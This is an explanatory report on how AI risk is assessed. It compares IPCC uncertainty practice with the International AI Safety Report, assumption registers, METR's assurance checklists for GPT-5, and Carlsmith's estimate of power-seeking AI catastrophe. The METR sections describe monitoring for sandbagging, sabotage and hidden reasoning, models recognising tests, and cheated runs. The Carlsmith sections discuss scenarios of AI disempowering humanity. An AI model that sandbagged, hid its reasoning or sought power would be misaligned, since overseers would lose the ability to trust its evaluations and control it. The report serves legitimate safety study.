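The Council's committee judged the process successful overall but found weaknesses. Authors working to a tight schedule did not always revise the text properly, and review editors did not always demand an explanation for rejected comments. The people in charge of each working group's report also chose its review editors, so the committee did not consider the review truly independent. IPCC rules required authors to flag sources that had not been peer reviewed, but the committee found few such flags. The missing flags mattered most outside the physical science, which Working Group I covers. An analysis of the 2001 assessment found that journal articles made up 84% of the references in Working Group I but only 59% in Working Group II and 36% in Working Group III.

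The committee had only four months and relied heavily on interviews and a questionnaire, so its evidence that authors neglect comments is weak beyond the glacier case. Its criticism of the uncertainty language is much better supported, because anyone could check the published statements.

Each working group applied the guidance for the 2007 assessment differently. Working Group I relied mainly on the likelihood scale. Working Group II preferred a confidence scale that, unlike the current one, had odds attached. "High confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. Working Group III used only ratings of evidence and agreement. Some of the difference made sense, because temperature measurements support a probability better than guesses about future energy policy do. But a government official reading all three summaries had to learn three systems.

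The most problems arose in Working Group II. It gave high confidence to a passage that included the claim that yields from rain-fed farming in some African countries "could be reduced by up to 50% by 2020". The evidence was a few unpublished studies. The wording was also almost impossible to refute, since a fall of 2% would satisfy "up to 50%". Working Group II also stated with very high confidence that some future impacts of climate change would harm nearly all European regions, but did not specify which impacts or when. The committee concluded that authors should not attach probabilities to statements this vague.

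Overlapping categories in the likelihood scale were also a problem. Working Group I had added extra categories, including "more likely than not" for anything above 50%, so an event with a 55% chance was both "more likely than not" and "about as likely as not".

#### How readers misread the words

Readers can misunderstand the likelihood terms even when authors use them consistently. The InterAcademy Council cites studies by Patt and Schrag (2003) and by Budescu and colleagues (2009), which found that people interpret the terms very differently. In Budescu's study, they did so even with the table of percentages in front of them. Readers who see only the words tend to underestimate high probabilities and overestimate low ones, so they may take "very unlikely" to mean well over 10%, the maximum the authors intended. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the text gave the words and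 numbers together.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also mention that readers may interpret a term differently depending on how serious the consequences sound. Two findings with the same probability, one about a catastrophic flood and the other about slightly earlier springs, could therefore leave different impressions. This is a good reason to print the percentage for AI risks, which range from petty fraud to human extinction.

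#### What the IPCC changed

The IPCC's member governments considered the review in October 2010. The IPCC attached four documents to its decisions: guidance on using literature, guidance on the role of review editors, a proposed protocol for handling errors in past reports, and a draft of the new uncertainty guidance. It also set up task groups on governance, conflicts of interest and communications.

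In the new guidance, Mastrandrea and colleagues removed the odds from the confidence scale and told authors not to treat confidence as a probability. These changes dealt with the worst misuse in Working Group II. The IPCC only partly followed other advice. The committee had wanted authors to state likelihoods in numbers as well as words, but the guidance only expresses a preference for a precise probability when there is enough information. Paragraph A.4.4 still uses "very likely" without a percentage. The committee had also recommended formal expert elicitation for key results where practical, because informal discussion aimed at consensus often produces ranges that are too narrow, but Mastrandrea and colleagues only ask authors to consider it "when appropriate".

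### How the International AI Safety Report compares

The closest counterpart in AI is the International AI Safety Report, which governments requested at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Like IPCC authors, its writers synthesise existing research and do not recommend policies.

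Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the latest review in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, to a group of senior researchers, and to representatives of industry and civil society. The writers considered the comments and adopted them "where appropriate". The description includes no review editor or anyone else assigned to check those decisions.

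The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) gives the Chair of the first edition more control than any single IPCC author has. The Chair makes the final decision on wording, and members of the advisory panel who still disagree can have their views recorded in a footnote or an appendix. Governments nominate the panel but do not approve the text line by line, and the 2026 edition carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent their views. This arrangement protects the writers from political bargaining over wording, but it also means that no government has committed itself to the findings.

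Bengio and colleagues name their reviewers, including 18 companies. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are among them, so leading developers commented on an assessment of their own products. At least five organisations, including SaferAI and the Alan Turing Institute, had people on the writing team and also appear as reviewers. These ties are hard to avoid in a small field, and company staff may know about errors that nobody else could catch. But neither the 2024 rules nor the 2026 account of the review provides for publishing comments and replies. Outsiders therefore could not find out whether a company had asked for milder wording and got it, or trace how an error occurred, as the InterAcademy Council did with the glaciers.

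The 2026 edition's description of its method includes no likelihood scale and no requirement for traceable accounts. The executive summary uses ordinary words instead, predicting, for example, that general-purpose AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks". In an IPCC report, "likely" would mean a probability of at least 66%, and the author would first have to specify which tasks and by what date. The summary also calls it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically. That rules out very little, but it honestly reflects how hard forecasting is, and the summary does not assign it "high confidence".

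The summary separates well-documented harms from speculative ones. For example, it describes scams and fraud that use AI-generated content as well documented, but notes that systematic data on their frequency and severity are limited. This gives readers some of the information in the IPCC's evidence ratings, but they have to work out the rating themselves.

The executive summary does not give section numbers for its findings, so a reader who wants the basis for the statement that an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in a competition has to search the cyber chapter. The chapters cite the original studies with numbered references, but these alone do not show why the writers trusted one study more than another, which a traceable account is meant to do.

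### Borrowing more from the IPCC

The Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued that climate change and other global problems show the value of a shared scientific understanding as a first step toward collective action. More recent proposals to learn from climate assessment concern the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, and they depart from the IPCC's procedures where those seem slow or too private.

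The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommends notes of dissenting opinions. It would also let an advisory council change the report's wording by a two-thirds vote on each amendment, and approve the final text by the same majority if consensus fails. The proposal acknowledges that this differs from the IPCC and justifies it by the broad range of issues the panel will cover. A vote would probably be quicker than an all-night negotiation, but two-thirds of a council can be wrong about a scientific finding. The report's writers would therefore need something like the IPCC scientists' power to refuse changes that contradict the chapters.

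Contributors to Tech Policy Press want each member of the AI panel to disclose their financial and professional interests publicly. They point out that the IPCC keeps such declarations confidential and has a standing committee review them, whereas the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' forms in a searchable database. The assumption tracking that Jackson and colleagues proposed is closer to the IPCC's traceable accounts than such disclosures are.

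One objection to using the IPCC's process for AI is that AI changes too quickly. Working Group I published its last three assessments in 2007, 2013 and 2021. According to Bengio and colleagues, the length of programming task that AI agents could complete reliably grew from under 10 minutes to about half an hour in a single year. An assessment that took six years would describe systems no longer in use. The UK government's 2024 rules allow for this pace by accepting high-quality sources that have not been peer reviewed. The 2026 edition covered evidence published before December 2025 and came out two months later. That schedule leaves no time for two formal rounds of review after the evidence closes, or for a week of negotiation between governments.

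The objection is strong against line-by-line approval but weak against most of the other practices. Defining "likely" as at least 66% takes no extra time once the writers have agreed on the definition, and adding section numbers to an executive summary is a small editorial job. The secretariat already collates the advisory panel's comments, so publishing them would mostly require the reviewers' consent, though some reviewers might write less candidly if their comments were public.

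Replying to every comment would take much longer. The InterAcademy Council suggested a quicker procedure, in which review editors would pick out the most important issues soon after the comments arrive. Authors would answer those in detail, reply briefly to other comments on substance, and ignore suggestions about grammar and style. Under that procedure, Saltz's comment about the glaciers would have needed a detailed answer only if a review editor had recognised its importance.

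Thin evidence may be a bigger obstacle than speed. If the AI report followed the 2010 guidance, it could give likelihoods only for well-defined outcomes that there were good grounds for assessing. Many findings about future risks would probably get "limited evidence, low agreement" and no probability. A government that wanted a number for one of those risks would still need a risk model or a group of forecasters.

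## Assumption registers, from military planning to METR's evaluation of GPT-5

An assumption register gives each assumption its own line, whereas IPCC authors explain theirs in prose, if at all. Military planners developed one of the fullest versions. The US Army had built its long-range plans around a Soviet threat that faded at the end of the 1980s, and analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method for identifying what else the Army's planners had taken for granted. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes the method.

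### RAND's method

Take an invented plan to defend an ally by shipping a tank division through one port within 30 days of a warning.

1. The planners list the plan's assumptions. They find unwritten ones by asking of each action why anyone would do it that way. Relying on a single port only makes sense if the port will be open.
2. They pick out the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force a major change of plan, and vulnerable if a plausible event could make it fail during the plan's lifetime. Stable fuel prices are vulnerable but not load-bearing. The open port is both.
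3. They define signposts, which are events or thresholds that show an assumption is getting weaker. The ally's main opposition party might promise to close the port to foreign troops.
4. They plan shaping actions, which help keep the assumption true, such as a treaty that guarantees access.
5. They plan hedging actions, which prepare for its failure, such as storing tanks in a second country.

An army that has hedged well can carry on after an assumption fails, but analysts have to recalculate a risk estimate. A register for a risk model therefore also needs to record how much the result would change if each assumption were false.

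### Assumptions logs and pedigree scores

In 2012 the UK's transport department cancelled a competition to run trains on the West Coast Main Line after finding errors in its own calculations, including a mix-up between amounts before and after inflation. The government then reviewed how its departments checked their models, and the Treasury published *The Aqua Book* (2015), its guidance on producing analysis. Departments that follow the guidance usually keep an assumptions log, which records each assumption's source, owner and last review date. Many logs also rate how good the evidence for each assumption is and how much the assumption affects the result. The log is mainly for the official who commissioned the analysis and may never open the model.

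A rating of "good" or "poor" doesn't tell that official why the evidence is weak. Funtowicz and Ravetz (1990) proposed a more detailed scheme in *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy*. They called it NUSAP, for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The first three are familiar from any measurement with an error bar. The assessment is an overall judgment of how reliable the number is, and the pedigree is a set of scores for how people produced it. A common version scores four criteria from 0 to 4. Here it is applied to two inputs of the fictitious cyber model, the attempts multiplier of 1.5 (from six interviews) and the damage per attack (from insurance claims):

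| Criterion | Meaning of 0 and 4 | Attempts multiplier | Damage per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | 0: no clear link to the quantity; 4: an exact measure of it | 2 | 3 |
| Empirical basis | 0: crude speculation; 4: a large sample of direct measurements | 1 | 3 |
| Method | 0: no visible rigour; 4: best available practice | 1 | 3 |
| Validation | 0: none; 4: a check against independent measurements | 0 | 2 |
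| Total out of 16 | | 4 | 11 |

Pedigree scores can reveal a weakness that the spread of answers doesn't show. If all six interviewees had read the same article, they might all answer 1.5, and the spread would be zero even though their agreement came from one source. But the scores are also judgments, and two raters could disagree about whether an interview is a "2" or a "1" as a proxy. Adding the scores also assumes that a step from 0 to 1 is worth as much as a step from 3 to 4. The scores are most useful next to a sensitivity analysis, because a poorly supported number that barely affects the total can be improved later.

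### A register for the cyber model

A register for the cyber model, which put annual damage at $317 million, might include these entries (the evidence is also fictitious):

| Assumption | Evidence | Owner | Effect if false | Signpost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers with AI make three attempts a year | Six interviews | Threat analyst | Six attempts: $634 million | Incident logs average four or more |
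| 8% of attempts succeed | Separate tests of running malware and evading detection | Test engineer | 12%: $475 million | Attackers get into decoy networks more than 10% of the time |
| A success costs $1.1 million | 400 insurance claims | Economist | $1.5 million: $432 million | The average claim passes $1.3 million |
| Skill at running malware is unrelated to skill at evading detection | None | Modeller | Half the attackers good at both: $495 million | The same testers do best at both tasks |
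| Attackers never run out of vulnerable firms | None | Modeller | 200 firms, each hit once: at most $220 million | New attacks mostly hit past victims |

For the attempts entry, which has the largest effect, a shaping action might be for AI companies to block accounts that run many intrusions at once, and a hedging action might be for small firms to keep backups offline.

The fourth column changes one assumption at a time, which can mislead. If attackers make six attempts and 12% succeed, damage rises to about $950 million, but adding the two separate increases to the original total gives only $792 million. If there are only 200 vulnerable firms, extra attempts add no damage. A team that keeps a register still has to run the model with several entries changed at once.

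### What OpenAI told METR about GPT-5

METR is a research nonprofit that assesses whether advanced AI systems could cause catastrophes. In August 2025 it published an evaluation of gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that writes out its reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) summarises METR's four tentative conclusions. METR thought it unlikely that the model would:

- speed up AI researchers more than tenfold
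- significantly mislead researchers about its abilities, or sabotage AI development
- manage "rogue replication", which means acquiring and holding on to the resources it needs to run independently of humans

The fourth conclusion was that the other three would probably still hold after some further development, up to an improvement as large as the one from OpenAI's earlier model o3 to GPT-5.

METR relied partly on its own tests. It estimated GPT-5's time horizon (the length of task the model completes half the time) to be about 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95% interval from 65 minutes to 4.5 hours. An automated monitor searched the model's reasoning in 789 runs for signs of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test) and found no clear evidence. But a tester who sees only the finished model cannot tell whether its training suppressed an ability or taught it to hide its reasoning,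 so METR also sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions about the model and its development.

METR did not publish the answers in full. The system card sets out three key assumptions, with summarised examples of what OpenAI asserted in support of each. It does not go through the consequences of a false answer row by row, but most of them follow from METR's argument:

| Assumption | OpenAI's assertions | What a false answer would undermine |
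|---|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to hide relevant information or otherwise distort the results | Nobody artificially suppressed relevant abilities; no direct training pressure to hide misaligned reasoning | The time horizon as a measure of real ability, and the search for sandbagging |
| The model is not much better than earlier ones at sandbagging and sabotage | Abilities fit the trend for the computing power used in training; no particular reason to think its reasoning is harder to monitor than METR assumed | The claim that the model could not have faked its results |
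| METR's results match what OpenAI's researchers know | No known evidence that directly contradicts METR; no known technique or tool that drastically improves performance | The time horizon as a guide to what the model can do with better tools |

The conclusions about research speed and rogue replication depend most on the time horizon being genuine, so a suppressed ability or an undisclosed tool would weaken them most. The conclusion about misleading researchers depends heavily on the model's written reasoning. Suppose, using invented numbers, that METR began with a 5% suspicion of sandbagging, and that a sandbagging model with candid reasoning had only a 5% chance of passing a search of that reasoning. A clean result would cut the suspicion to about 0.3%. If training had taught the model to hide such reasoning, its chance of passing might be 90%, and a clean result would leave the suspicion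 almost unchanged, at about 4.5%.

METR acknowledged that a sufficiently capable model could undermine its tests. It thought that faking the results robustly and without detection would have required a leap in the model's abilities, in its access to tools and resources, or in how far its reasoning departed from what it was doing. After reviewing background information from OpenAI, METR considered such a leap unlikely. A false assertion in that information could therefore reopen all four conclusions, although it would not prove any of them wrong.

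METR could partly check some of the assertions. It could compare the time horizon with the long-term trend, and it found at least seven tasks on which the model always failed, apparently because it genuinely lacked the ability. It also read some of the model's reasoning by hand and found that the model sometimes correctly identified that it was being tested, and once named the exact METR task. But only OpenAI knew how it had trained the model and what its own researchers had found.

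The exact wording also matters, because "no direct training pressure" leaves room for indirect pressure and "no known evidence" depends on who looked for it. Sato, writing for METR in a comment on the forum LessWrong, said that the public report omitted details and specific language from the checklist, and that no redaction affected the conclusions. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI chose those qualifiers or METR introduced them when summarising.

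METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) credits the checklist with increasing METR's confidence that the test results were not misleading. That is reasonable if a company is less likely to lie in answer to a specific question than to leave something out when nobody asks. But METR pointed out that by the time it had the answers, the best time to act on any serious risk would already have passed, because the risks it examined also apply to a company's internal use of a model and to theft of the model.

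### How METR changed the practice

Three months later, METR used the checklist again for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, and published five assumptions instead of three. METR said it had not independently verified OpenAI's statements and was assuming they were true. The system card's account of the GPT-5 evaluation has no such statement, though the assertions in it concern the same kind of internal facts.

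One new assumption was that the model had no unexpectedly easy opportunities to sabotage safety or security at OpenAI. OpenAI asserted that it did not rely on the model for critical safety functions, and that the model could not perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. OpenAI also changed its answer about ways to improve performance. In August it said it knew of no technique that would improve performance drastically, but in November it said it had shared any such technique with METR. The second answer is more useful to an evaluator, who can try the techniques.

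The fifth assumption concerned METR's forecast of how far OpenAI's models might improve over the next six months. Its worst case was a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR used 20 hours as a more cautious ceiling, which was still below the level it considered necessary for catastrophe by the routes it studied. The only support listed in the table is that OpenAI "shared confidential information related to our assumptions". Readers can see that METR had some basis for the ceiling, but they cannot judge that basis.

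Registers also go out of date quickly. One assertion in the November table still refers to GPT-5's reasoning, perhaps because someone copied it from August. OpenAI answered the most critical questions on 10 November, METR learned on 11 November which model version was final, and on 12 November it heard that a bug might have affected its tests. An entry about "the model" is hard to check unless it gives a version and a date.

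METR calculated the effect of some errors it could test for itself. It had counted runs as failures when the model cheated, which gave a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. Counting those runs as successes and dropping seven faulty tasks raised the estimate to about 5 hours 15 minutes, which METR still considered far from concerning. The effect of errors in OpenAI's assertions was harder to calculate, because METR had no differently trained version of the model for comparison.

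The 20-hour ceiling could have served as a signpost, but it soon became hard to check. In June, shortly after the six months were up, METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR used a revised set of tasks and did not consider either figure robust, so nobody could tell from the measurement whether the model was above or below 20 hours. METR instead relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

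For that evaluation, OpenAI updated its answers to a newer METR questionnaire, but METR's post does not list the assertions. The public can therefore see less of the register than in 2025, though METR may know more. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff also had to approve the post, as they had in November. METR describes an informal understanding that they were checking only for confidential material, and says it did not change its conclusions in response. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, which would include its questionnaire answers.

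#### From company assurances to inspection

The questionnaire came from a larger assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in METR's *Progress Report March* (2026). METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used them. The evidence still included company statements, such as that they had not intentionally trained AI reasoning to look legible. But METR also asked about the models' architecture, and one of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. METR now prefers to assess companies periodically instead of assessing each model at release. This should help with the problem of late access, because outsiders can examine how a company uses a model internally before the model launches.

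A second such exercise ran from August to October 2026, according to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. METR also proposes to analyse whether a developer's training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment, a question OpenAI answered in 2025 with an assurance.

METR (2026) also reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Anthropic had cited a staff survey about use of the model. In its updated review, METR called the results "little evidence about the level of overall risk", because of the sample size, the framing of the questions, and earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to similar surveys. It found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. A register that listed only "staff survey" under "evidence" would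 have hidden these faults, whereas pedigree scores for method and validation would have given someone a reason to look for them.

Few outside reviewers get this much information. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), even the best third-party assessments of AI lack features that are standard in older industries, such as independent auditors who draw extensively on non-public information. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. These levels would help readers distinguish claims that an auditor has tested from those that a company has only asserted.

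### Writing down a whole assessment

METR asked about the assumptions behind a few conclusions. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much broader record. It adapts the nuclear industry's method to AI and provides a workbook for developers, evaluators and regulators. For each risk, assessors estimate the harm's likelihood and severity in wide bands, such as powers of ten. They also document their evidence, assumptions and reasoning, and note the uncertainty at each step so that a reader can follow how it builds up. The workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

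The assessors search for risks using a four-category taxonomy: what an AI system can do, what it knows, what tools and access it has, and which parts of society it could affect. In "bottleneck analysis", they ask what would become possible if one item reached its highest plausible level while everything else stayed fixed. For the cyber model, they might keep the system's skills the same but give it stolen passwords and unlimited running time. This exercise could expose the assumption that every attack needs a human attacker.

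Wisakanto and colleagues choose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. This is sensible for finding neglected risks, but it makes the results depend heavily on the bands. An assessor who is unsure whether a harm has a probability of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 has to pick one or report both, and the report card combines many such choices. The abstract describes a method and a workbook but gives no result for a named AI system. If two teams each published a completed workbook for the same well-known model, readers could compare their assumptions and see whether the taxonomy had led them to the same risks.

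European rules require a less detailed record. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable general-purpose models, and a company that signs it must send the EU's AI Office a report on such a model before releasing it. The report has to include:

- estimates of the model's systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to the public or society
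- the uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other systems
- a justification for why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins
- the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold

The last item is close to a signpost. But the Code explicitly requires companies to explain only their assumptions about the use of the model, and it does not require them to name an owner for each assumption or state its effect on the estimate. A company could arguably comply without disclosing that its attempts multiplier came from six interviews. The public would see even less, because companies need to publish only a summary of the report, and only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

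### Assumptions nobody thought to list

A register can contain only assumptions that somebody has noticed, and the most dangerous ones may be those the whole team shares. Wisakanto and colleagues distinguish "unknown knowns", risks that people could understand but have overlooked, from "unknown unknowns", which nobody yet understands or knows to look for. A systematic search can help with the first group. RAND's question about why anyone would act this way, or a taxonomy that makes an assessor consider the system's access to passwords, may reveal an assumption that an assessor without such prompts would miss.

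Asking other people can also help uncover missing assumptions. METR thought of questions that OpenAI might not have volunteered answers to. METR's own published list grew between August and November, so the August version was incomplete, and nobody knows how many assumptions are still missing. METR and OpenAI belong to a small field in which many people have read the same papers, so they may miss the same assumptions.

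Noticing an assumption is often easier than drawing attention to it. The Reactor Safety Study recognized that control rods might fail together, and IPCC reviewers questioned the Himalayan glacier claim before publication, but nobody made either weak point prominent enough to change the result. A register entry stating that the control-rod estimate could change by a factor of a million would have been hard to overlook.

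For assumptions that remain unlisted, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend leaving ample buffer in the estimate. METR had such a buffer in November 2025, since its 20-hour ceiling was about seven times the time horizon it had measured for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If an unlisted assumption had been false and the true time horizon was five times the measured one, it would still have been below the ceiling. The buffer would have helped much less with a model that was hiding most of its capabilities.

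## Carlsmith's six-premise estimate of AI catastrophe, re-estimated by reviewers

METR listed the assumptions behind its conclusions about GPT-5 but did not say how likely each one was to be true. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives a probability for each of its six premises. Together, the premises make up the claim that, by 2070, AI systems will seek power in ways nobody intended, permanently take control away from humans, and so cause an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith loosely defines as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. He multiplied the six probabilities to get about 5%.

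Carlsmith worked for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds research on AI risk. Open Philanthropy asked a range of reviewers for their own probabilities on the same premises. It later paid for a second exercise, in which the forecasting company Good Judgment put the questions to superforecasters, who are generalists with an unusually accurate record on short-range questions. Most participants kept Carlsmith's six steps and changed only the numbers, so it is easy to see where they disagreed with him.

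### The six premises

The report is about what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which have three properties. They have advanced capability, meaning they outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They make plans in pursuit of objectives. They also have strategic awareness, meaning they represent fairly accurately what would follow from gaining power over humans.

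| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
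| High-impact failures: some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: the loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability is conditional on all the earlier premises being true. The 40% for disempowerment therefore applies only if AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage.

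Carlsmith took the 65% for timelines from his own forecast of AI progress and invited readers to substitute theirs. He found alignment difficulty much harder to judge. Developers select systems for measurable good behaviour without directly controlling their objectives, and a system might pretend to be safer than it is. But developers have decades to improve their methods, ordinary testing should reveal many problems, and liability gives companies a reason not to release a system they distrust. On disempowerment, he noted that a trillion dollars of damage equals about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less severe than humanity losing control of the world. He thought a society that had allowed that much damage would be in serious trouble, though it might still recover.

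Carlsmith also reported a sensitivity test in a footnote. Low values for the premises gave a total of about 1%, and high values gave about 40%. He did not list those values, so readers cannot tell which premises he was least sure of. The values need not have been extreme, since six premises at 46% each give about 1%, and six at 86% each give about 40%. His central estimate also varied between 1% and 10% with his mood and what he had been thinking about.

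He regarded the product as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises were false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity even if the incentives were weak. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The revised report still gives the 2021 probabilities for the premises, which makes the change hard to review. A change to the timelines premise alone can't explain the increase, because even at 100% it would lift the product only to 7.9%. Only alignment difficulty or disempowerment could take the product past 10% alone, by rising from 40% to about 78%. Carlsmith may instead have raised several premises a little, or given more weight to catastrophes that the six premises don't cover.

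### Twelve reviews and their totals

Reviewers filled in a form, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, which asked them to summarise the argument in their own words, say what they found unclear or unconvincing, and give a rough probability for each premise. Open Philanthropy collected the forms and by default passed the answers to Carlsmith. He wrote replies in several of the copies that Open Philanthropy later published. Reviewers could send private remarks by email.

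Twelve reviewers let Open Philanthropy publish their comments, but a thirteenth, an academic economist, did not. The twelve include four philosophers (Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace), several people who work on AI risk, a forecaster, an anonymous software engineer and an anonymous computer scientist.

Their totals ran from 0.00002% (Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk). Seven were below Carlsmith's 5%, five were above it, and the median was a little under 3%. The median is weak evidence of what informed people in general believe, because Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers and they did not all work separately. The forecaster, Eli Lifland, whose review appeared more than a year after the first ones, built on an objection Soares had made.

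The premises show where such a large gap came from. Lifland put the total at 30%, about 1.4 million times Thorstad's figure:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Lifland | Thorstad | Lifland's answer divided by Thorstad's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 65% | 75% | 0.9 |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 20% | 4.5 |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 75% | 0.1% | 750 |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 90% | 30% | 3 |
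| Disempowerment | 40% | 80% | 0.5% | 160 |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 98% | 1.0 |

Thorstad thought APS systems were more likely to arrive by 2070 than Lifland did, and the two gave nearly the same probability that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe. Almost all of the gap between their overall estimates comes from their different estimates for alignment difficulty and disempowerment.

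Thorstad's answers were unusual, however. Nine other reviewers gave numbers for at least the first five premises. Their estimates ranged from 15% to 80% for alignment difficulty and from 20% to 95% for disempowerment. The ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest was larger for timelines (10% to 90%) and high-impact failures (10% to 95%).

### What the reviewers disagreed about

Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, agreed that the risk was at least 5% but called that number "much too low". He used a three-premise version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix. The premises are that APS systems become possible, that safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, and that the unsafe ones then cause an existential catastrophe by disempowering humans. Carlsmith assigned these premises probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%,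 while Soares assigned roughly 85%, 95% and 95%. Most of Soares's hope of avoiding catastrophe by 2070 rested on the technology arriving later than he expected.

Soares and Carlsmith differ most on the last answer. Soares expects AI abilities to arrive in jumps, so society may get little practice with dangerous but manageable systems. He argued that an AI system that has worked out 90% of the design for a lethal nanomachine cannot do 90% of the damage, but one that finishes the design might kill everyone. Carlsmith replied that technologies often improve gradually even when there seems to be a sharp threshold. The first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and it took years for one to be able to cross the Atlantic.

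Lifland thought the question's framing would lead readers to ask whether one AI system would take over, when they should ask how humanity could reach a state in which nobody releases such a system. The difference matters if many companies and governments can build one. If 20 developers each independently have a 10% chance of releasing a system that takes over, the chance that at least one does so is 88%. Carlsmith agreed that the number of developers was important, but he thought Lifland's broader idea of a "win state" would bring in too many other problems, such as people misusing AI systems that work as intended.

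Thorstad wanted a better argument that planning systems would tend to seek power, and he doubted that humans would lose power permanently. Someone who isn't convinced that planning leads to power-seeking has little reason to think power-seeking will be hard to avoid, which helps explain an estimate as low as 0.1%.

Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, accepted Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty but put disempowerment at 20%. He expected other AI systems, companies and armies to keep a misaligned system in check, much as rivals and institutions constrain Amazon and China. He added that governments could, if necessary, intercept shipments of computer chips or bomb data centres. Carlsmith replied that chimpanzees are powerless even though no single human rules the world and humans compete fiercely with one another. He argued that competition among AI systems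 would protect people only if people, or AI systems they control, could keep up, and Aschenbrenner expected many specialised AI systems to help them do so. Carlsmith doubted that those systems could compete with ones that can plan, and pointed out that if nobody knows how to align APS systems, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one.

Garfinkel found the report much clearer than most writing on the subject, but he was unsure what would count as "permanent disempowerment". He asked whether a world dominated by computer emulations of human minds would qualify. Carlsmith replied that it would depend on whether the emulations counted as human and how far people had chosen the change. Garfinkel put disempowerment at 30%. Another reviewer could give the same number with a different set of outcomes in mind, and the spreadsheet of answers would not show the difference.

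### The superforecasters' numbers

In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of them classed as AI experts, read the report and independently answered a similar survey. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where they and other superforecasters could challenge one another and revise their answers. The final figures, from May 2023, are the median of everyone's last forecast, including those who joined later, though people often attribute these figures to the original 21.

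| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 | May 2023 compared with Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% | 1.2 times higher |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% | 1.1 times higher |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% | 1.5 times higher |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% | 2.6 times lower |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% | 8 times lower |
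| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% | 2.4 times lower |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 25 times lower |
| Stated total | 5% | 0.3% | 1% | 5 times lower |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first half of the argument, that people would have strong reasons to build APS systems and great difficulty making them safe. Their first three answers in May 2023 multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. They were less worried about what would happen next. They put the disempowerment premise at 5%, one eighth of his 40%. If Carlsmith had changed only that answer to match theirs, his total would have dropped from 5.1% to about 0.6%.

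#### Why the total was 1% and the product 0.2%

The six medians for May 2023 multiply to 0.2%, but the superforecasters' stated total was 1%. Neither figure is a mistake, because Good Judgment took the median of the totals separately from the median for each premise. The following invented example has three forecasters and two premises:

| Forecaster | First premise | Second premise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
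| A | 90% | 10% | 9% |
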